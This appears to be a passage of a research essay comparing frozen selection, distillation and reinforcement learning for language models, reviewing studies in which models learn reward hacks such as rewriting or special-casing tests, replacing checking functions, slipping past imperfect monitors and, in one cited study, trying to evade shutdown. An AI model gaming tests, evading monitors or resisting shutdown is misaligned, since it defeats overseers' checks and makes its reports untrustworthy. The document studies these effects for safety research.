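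They trained two models on science questions in four subjects. The table gives the average share of questions solved in one attempt and in at least one of sixteen attempts.

| Model and method | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

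Self-distillation looks equally good or better on a single attempt, but further attempts improve its results much less. An experiment that matched methods only on single-attempt reward would not show this difference.

The ideal solution of the method shows where the loss comes from. With a KL penalty of strength β, and a teacher fixed at the original model $\pi_0$, it is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid y')}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right),$$

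where $y'$ is a correct attempt shown to the teacher. An attempt gains probability according to how much more likely it looks after the teacher has seen $y'$. Suppose the original model uses one correct strategy twice as often as another. Most demonstrations will then show the common strategy. If they raise its log-probability by one nat on average and leave the rare one unchanged, the ratio grows from 2 to 5.4 without a penalty and to 3.3 with β = 1. KL-penalised reinforcement learning would ideally keep it at 2.

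In the graph task described earlier, some routes to the target were shorter than others during training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues then tested the models on graphs where a missing link blocked some of the routes. The self-distilled models failed completely on these graphs because they had learned to rely on the shorter, easier routes. Showing the teacher a more varied set of correct paths from other models did not help. A self-distilled model could similarly have no alternative to offer if an operator vetoed its usual solution.

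### Selecting among altered copies of the model

Evolution strategies apply selection to the weights themselves. The developer makes N copies of a model, adds random noise to every weight in each copy and scores the copies on the task. The model then moves towards the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

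Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy i, $Z_i$ is that copy's standardised score and α is the step size. The method doesn't need backpropagation, which computes how each weight affected the result. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that, on average, the unstandardised update follows the gradient of the reward, smoothed over nearby settings of the weights. A comparison with GRPO therefore tests two ways of estimating an improvement more than it tests selection against gradients.

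The copies make fresh attempts at every step, so if fresh attempts were enough to prevent forgetting, evolution strategies should forget little. Three studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether evolution strategies forget little.

| Study | Training | Other abilities under evolution strategies | Under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | Countdown, 200 examples | About 10% lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense | Stable |
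| Hoy and colleagues | Four tasks in sequence, 200 examples each | Knowledge −3.7 points, instructions +2.2 | Knowledge +0.8, instructions −1.3 |
| Ba and colleagues | School mathematics, two epochs, three models | Solved in 32 attempts: up slightly in all three models | Down slightly in all three |

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that the model kept losing earlier abilities after it had stopped improving on Countdown, at around 200 steps. They attribute the loss to the size and spread of the weight changes, which were about a thousand times larger than GRPO's and affected nearly every weight, whereas GRPO left about 95% of weights almost unchanged. The spread is a doubtful explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement-learning updates to a low-precision number format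 that rounds small changes away. With a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the large changes as mostly noise. Even if the scores carried no information, each step would still move the weights randomly, and after T steps the squared distance from the start would be about $\alpha^2dT/N$ for a model with d weights. Their model had about 4 billion weights, with N = 30, α = 0.00075 and 100 steps per task. The formula gives a distance of 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement was what chance alone would have produced. GRPO moved the same model by 1.0 and 1.8.

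Selection doesn't filter out noise that has no effect on the score, and that noise may affect something the scorer doesn't measure. Hoy and colleagues found signs of this in the model's outputs. Training on mathematics shifted its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and by 0.01 under GRPO. Averaged over three runs, the shift on other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task under evolution strategies and 23% under GRPO. The runs varied so much that the size of this gap is uncertain.

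Ba and colleagues also found 41 to 44 times as much movement under evolution strategies, but no broad forgetting. They suspect that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw came from overfitting to a small training set. That would also fit the results of Hoy and colleagues, who likewise used 200 examples per task and found that training for 300 steps per task damaged earlier tasks far more than training for 100. Nobody has yet varied only the number of examples.

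The advantage over GRPO that Ba and colleagues report for evolution strategies also depends on the number of attempts. With 32 attempts, average scores on the five tasks outside training changed by +0.2 to +2.2 points under evolution strategies and by −0.1 to −1.6 under GRPO. With a single attempt, the order reverses, with changes of −0.5 to +1.5 points under evolution strategies and +0.7 to +2.3 under GRPO. Based on these numbers, an operator who plans to select from many attempts might prefer evolution strategies, while one who will use the first answer would prefer GRPO. A person can read a kept attempt but can't inspect the changes from either method in the same way, because each candidate in evolution strategies randomly alters billions of weights and each GRPO update spreads a small adjustment across them.

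## Does rejecting a behaviour keep it out of the trained model?

Under frozen selection, an exploit that the operator recognises and rejects never goes into use. Training a model only on the remaining attempts does not reliably keep the exploit out of the model. In some experiments, the trained model did not produce the rejected exploits. In others, it produced more exploits than before training, because the filter removed the exploits but kept other traces of how the attempts came about.

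### What rejection should achieve on paper

In the toy task with a pass/fail scorer, the base model produces five honest successes for every exploit. If a reader recognises and rejects nine exploits in ten, exploits fall from 16.7% of the kept attempts to 2.0%. If the model is frozen, the rate stays at 2.0% only while the reader keeps checking. A model trained to fit the kept attempts perfectly would also produce 2.0% exploits, but would no longer need the reader to maintain that rate. If the operator then sampled from this model, rejected nine in ten of the remaining exploits and trained again, the rate would fall to 0.2%. By this reasoning, training makes rejection more effective because each round builds on the last.

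The calculation treats an attempt as a single choice. A real attempt is a long string of tokens, often with reasoning before the answer, and supervised learning makes all of it more likely. A filter that checks only the answer accepts whatever reasoning came before it.

### A clean training set that raised the exploit rate

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it programming exercises and their test cases, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which they counted as an exploit. When they also instructed the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, it wrote exploits in 28% of its attempts.

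They drew ten attempts per exercise, discarded those that another language model judged to be exploits, and kept one of the rest at random. They then trained on the resulting 146 clean attempts in two ways. Standard training left the instruction in the prompt. The alternative, which they call re-contextualization, removed it, so the model learned to give the same attempts in response to the exercise alone.

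Standard training lowered the exploit rate on new exercises of the same kind. Re-contextualized training raised it significantly above the untrained model's rate, although the training set contained no exploits.

A frozen system with the same instruction, judge and checks would have given its users the same 146 attempts, all free of the rejected behaviour, yet the model trained on them still showed it. This is direct evidence that changing the weights can bring back behaviour that selection had filtered out. But this required changing the prompt between sampling and training, which ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not involve. Developers do sometimes change the prompt this way, for instance to train in the benefit of a long, carefully written instruction so that users don't have to supply it.

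The reasoning in the kept attempts suggests how the exploits returned. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these attempts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. One exercise asked for the largest of three numbers, and a test gave 10 as the expected answer when the right answer was 30. In its reasoning, the model planned to return the first number in such cases, but it then wrote correct code. The filter rightly accepted the code, and training reinforced the plan along with it.

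The plan could matter more than the code because supervised learning raises the logit of a chosen option in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the option's current probability. If a model already writes honest code 95% of the time, the increase for honest code is proportional to 0.05. If it would reason about satisfying the tests only 5% of the time without the instruction, the increase for that reasoning is proportional to 0.95, which is 19 times as large. In standard training the instruction already makes such reasoning likely, so the increase is much smaller.

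Training can then raise the exploit rate by making the model consider special-casing more often, even if the model goes through with it a smaller share of the time. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10% of its attempts and goes through with it in half of those, for an exploit rate of 5%. If training makes it consider special-casing in 40% of attempts, the exploit rate falls only if it goes through with it in fewer than one in eight of those. A model that fit the clean set perfectly would never go through with it, so longer training might reverse the effect.

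### Objections to the experiment

Readers of the post asked whether the judge had missed some exploits. It had missed two or three, which Azarbal found while checking a large part of the set by hand and removed. The effect had also appeared in an earlier version that needed no judge, because the model chose between two ready-made programs, one honest and one special-cased.

The effect also depends on how often the model exploited tests before training. Azarbal and colleagues trained three other OpenAI models on clean attempts written by GPT-4o-mini. The exploit rate rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited the tests often. The 1 − π rule predicts this, because a model that often exploits the tests gives honest code a lower probability, so training on honest code raises that probability more. In every model, re-contextualized training still left more exploits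 than standard training did.

Re-contextualized training on clean attempts produced nearly as many exploits as standard training on exploits alone, but this is one of the main comparisons and it is weaker than it looks. A reader objected that the standard training kept the instruction in the prompt, so it could teach the model to exploit the tests only when told to. The closer comparison is training on exploits with the instruction removed, which produced the most exploits of all. The objection is sound, but it does not affect the rise in exploits over the untrained model.

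The most useful next test would be to delete the reasoning and train on the code alone. Several readers expected this to remove most of the effect, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be informative. If the readers are right, an operator could prevent much of the harm by rejecting suspicious reasoning as well as bad code. The evidence comes from a single kind of task, and Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains the exploits of today's leading models.

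### Traits that a reader cannot find

A trait can pass to the trained model through samples in which even a careful reader would find nothing to reject. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They had a teacher model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest, and the student still acquired the trait. This happened when the teacher and student shared a base model, but generally not when their base models differed.

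A simplified derivation shows why the shared base matters. Let the student start with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher have weights $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared error, one step at learning rate η changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

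$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, $J\delta$ no longer describes the difference between their outputs and the guarantee no longer holds. Filtering also weakens the guarantee because it changes which outputs the student is trained on, but filtering by meaning removes little from a list of numbers.

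Subliminal learning cannot fully explain the result with the programming exercises, because the data also affected models other than the one that generated it. Subliminal learning may have contributed, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which was trained on its own attempts.

In one round of best-of-n distillation with an unchanged prompt, the base model is its own teacher, so δ in the derivation is zero and there is no hidden trait to pass on. In expert iteration that restarts from the original weights each round, as STaR does, the original model learns from examples written by a later version of itself. The two models share a base and differ slightly in their weights, which are the conditions for subliminal learning. A trait from an early round could therefore survive the restart even if someone read the whole last dataset and found nothing wrong. This is a prediction from the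 algebra, not an experimental result.

### Exploits that spread to other tasks

A reader can reject only what appears in the kept attempts, and training on one kind of exploit can produce others. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) studied this with expert iteration in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, building eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a bad answer could score well. The four training sets involved relatively mild faults, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The four test sets offered opportunities for more serious faults, such as actions that affect the world.

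Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues first taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason in a scratchpad that the scorer ignored. In each of 15 rounds, they sampled five answers to each of 100 prompts from each training set and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. On the four test sets, exploits became 2.6 times as common on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about an email assistant to 19 points on one about selecting code.

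None of the kept attempts came from the test sets, so someone searching the training data for those exploits would have found none. But GPT-4 Turbo's labels of scratchpad samples from before and after training showed that the model had come to reason more often about what the other person believed and how its answer would be evaluated. A careful reader of the scratchpads might have suspected that this reasoning would carry over to other tasks, but could hardly have predicted by how much.

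Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general. In separate experiments, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues trained models on prepared examples of either exploits or helpful, honest and harmless answers. In most settings, even the good answers raised the exploit rate compared with no examples. They suggest that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safeguards, and that practice also teaches the model how to answer this type of question. Exploit examples raised the exploit rate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 over the best-performing baseline in each setting. The expert-iteration run had no such baseline. If fine-tuning on good answers would also have raised its exploit rate, the figure of 2.6 overstates the exploits' contribution.

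In another condition of these experiments, the researchers left the weights unchanged and put twenty examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. When the examples included scratchpad reasoning, exploits spread readily among the four training sets, which resemble one another, but poorly to the test sets. They spread further with fine-tuning. This suggests that changing the weights makes exploits spread more widely, but fine-tuning used hundreds of examples, so the amount of data could also explain the difference. Deleting the examples from the prompt also removes their effect.

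Other studies have filtered exploits by how much harm they do. The dataset in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025) contains 1,073 dialogues in which an assistant games the metric for a low-stakes task, such as a requirement for short sentences. The researchers filtered out harmful behaviour such as lying or dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 trained on this set still gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including encouragement to poison a husband, and tried to evade shutdown. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on low-harm exploits raised the rate of successful high-harm exploits from 28% to 78%. These tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes such generalisation easier.

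These results show that rejecting the worst behaviour can fail to keep it out of the trained model if milder forms of it remain in the data. Because the training data consisted of exploits in both cases, the results are not evidence that a clean set is dangerous. The risk also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found that after fine-tuning, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised to new exploits much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

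### When the filter lets a few exploits through

Most real filters will miss a few exploits, so a kept set is more likely to be nearly clean than perfectly clean. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how a few missed exploits can affect the trained model. They turned the Countdown puzzle into a programming task in which the model could edit both the solution file and the test file. Passing the test was the proxy reward, and a separate check against the original puzzle gave an exact gold measure.

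The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nearly 190 of these (about 1.2%) were exploits. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes used an exploit, such as changing the test so that it always passed. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the kept solutions and then trained them with GRPO, using the exploitable test as the scorer.

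Of eight models trained with GRPO alone, only two learned to exploit the test. The fine-tuned models also began GRPO with exploit rates near zero, so checking them at that point would have revealed almost nothing. Yet by the end of training, 96.3% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's most likely answers were exploits, although the model had not learned to exploit the test with GRPO alone. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly exploited the test at all.

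The few bad examples also influenced which exploit the models used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered exploits through GRPO alone changed the puzzle's target number instead. Someone who had read the 190 bad examples could have predicted the form of the exploit, but not that it would become the dominant behaviour.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of exploits in a training set of 2,000 examples. Exploits appeared earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. In two of the three small models they tested, the final exploit rate was also higher, at about 45% to 52%, compared with 19% and 40% when the share was 5%. The third model reached about 80% whatever the share.

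Finally, they removed every exploit from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the same GRPO training. Exploits stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any condition. Rejection kept the behaviour out here, even though the later training still rewarded it. However, Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to exploit the test under GRPO alone either, so the clean data only preserved an existing resistance. The filter also relied on an exact check of each solution, which few operators have.

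Two differences may explain why clean data worked here and failed with the programming exercises. O4-mini wrote its solutions under the ordinary task prompt, so no hidden instruction influenced them. It also belongs to a different model family from the models trained on its solutions, which makes subliminal learning unlikely.

The amplification came from policy-gradient training, but selection might have produced it too. An exploit works on every puzzle, including the hardest ones, which the model cannot solve honestly. Only exploits pass on those puzzles, so expert iteration with the same scorer would keep them too. Khalifa and colleagues did not run expert iteration, so their results do not show whether it would have spread the exploits more slowly.

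The models also exploited tests in other coding tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits after GRPO, up from 3% in the original model. Many of these exploits used a different trick, writing the expected answers into the code, which a veto on rewriting tests would not have covered.

### Dropping exploits or penalising them

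During reinforcement learning, a developer can reject a detected exploit by dropping it from the update or by penalising it, and the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose an undetected exploit earns a reward of 1, the average reward in its group is $m$, and a monitor flags a share $c$ of exploits. If the penalty cancels the reward, a flagged exploit scores 0. With the group average as the baseline, the average push on an exploit is

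$$\text{dropping: }(1-c)(1-m),\qquad \text{penalising: }1-c-m.$$

This holds $m$ fixed and ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Dropping never gives a negative push, so with an imperfect monitor it only slows the growth of exploits. With $c=0.9$ and $m=0.2$, dropping gives a push of +0.08 and penalising gives −0.10. But if the model rarely succeeds and $m$ is only 0.05, exploits get a positive push even with the penalty.

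The same algebra applies to false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest successes, their average push is lower by $fm$ under penalties than under dropping. Penalties should therefore suppress exploits better than dropping does, but do more damage to the skill the developer wants.

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared the two on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt named the function that would check the solution, and a flaw in the setup let the model replace that function with its own. Qwen3-4B did so in only 0.09% of attempts before training. After 200 steps of GRPO with no safeguard, it exploited the flaw in about 79% of attempts, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway.

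With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced the exploit rate to about 0%, while dropping flagged samples reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those from training without the flaw, though it is unclear why.

The 0.9% is small, but the researchers had expected none, because no exploit ever contributed to an update. They attribute it to attempts that solved the problem but also replaced the checking function. The monitor classified these attempts as clean because their solutions were correct, and they became more common during training. As with the reasoning in the programming exercises, the filter was based on the outcome, so it accepted attempts that contained part of the exploit. A rule against any replacement of the function would have excluded them.

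Wong and colleagues also tried four imperfect monitors: two that were wrong in 10% and 30% of cases, a probe that read the model's internal activity, and another language model. They ran each combination of monitor and method three times. Across all five monitors, including the perfect one, the exploit rate ended above 20% in four of the 15 runs that dropped flagged attempts and one of the 15 that penalised them. This agrees with the algebra, but if the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. At the same monitor accuracy, dropping flagged attempts led to 2.3% better programming performance than penalising them, consistent with the expected harm from false alarms.

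In one failed run, the monitor flagged more than half of all attempts, so the few exploits it missed made up most of what remained in the update. In a run with penalties, the exploits the monitor missed kept the average reward for exploits above that of other attempts, and exploits spread. In runs where exploits took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, but there were too few such runs to show that the training caused the fall.

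Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for an exploit by 25%, 50% or 75%. Every penalty brought exploits below 20% while honest performance kept improving, even though an exploit still received more reward than a failure. The average reward may again explain this. Under the 75% penalty, an exploit receives 0.25, so it becomes less likely once the average exceeds 0.25, and a model that solves many puzzles honestly soon reaches that level.

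Both studies also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for exploits during training and removes the request before use. In re-contextualization, by contrast, the request is present during sampling but absent during training. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the exploit rate reached nearly 100% during training and fell almost to zero once the request was removed. Wong and colleagues' results varied greatly between runs, and some of their models exploited the test almost as often without the request. At least in the favourable cases, the model learned to exploit the test only when asked. An operator inspecting a training set therefore needs to see the prompts used in sampling and in training, as well as the attempts.

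### What frozen selection would have done

Wong and colleagues did not test selection from a frozen model, but the untrained model's exploit rate allows an estimate. If 0.09% of attempts are exploits, best-of-16 sampling would select one at most 1.4% of the time, even with the exploitable scorer and no monitor. Training with the same scorer led to an exploit rate of 79%.

Much of the apparent safety of frozen weights in this comparison comes from weaker optimisation, because best-of-16 would also have a lower proxy reward than the trained model. On a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, only an exploit passes, so matching the trained model's score would take many more draws. If the exploit rate were the same on every problem, 59% of 1,000-draw sets would contain at least one exploit, and the scorer would select it on any problem the model could not otherwise solve.

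A monitor strengthens the case for keeping the weights frozen. Stronger selection from a frozen model can still pick exploits that the monitor misses, but it cannot make the model produce new kinds of exploit or produce the old ones more often. Training can do both, whether it rejects flagged attempts or penalises them.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it bears on | Condition with unchanged weights |
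|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues | Whether training kept the instruction used in sampling | Changed weights | The kept attempts are what frozen selection would have delivered |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, expert iteration | The model before and after training | Selection and changed weights together | None with selection |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, prepared examples | Fine-tuning or examples in the prompt | Changed weights | Yes, but with far fewer examples |
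| Khalifa and colleagues | How many exploits remained in the training set | Quality of the filter before training | None with selection |
| Wong and colleagues | Dropping or penalising flagged attempts | Rejection compared with negative gradients | Untrained model only, without selection |
| Cloud and colleagues | Whether teacher and student shared a base | Changed weights | None with selection |

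None of these experiments compares frozen selection, a distilled copy of it and policy-gradient training at equal proxy reward. Wong and colleagues' open-source environment would suit this comparison because it already has an exact check for exploits and a known starting rate for them. The experimenter could use the same monitor in all three arms, and train a second distilled model after also rejecting correct solutions that replaced the checking function. If exploits returned only in the first distilled model, the cause would be what its filter accepted. If they returned in both, rejecting those additional solutions would not be enough to prevent exploits.
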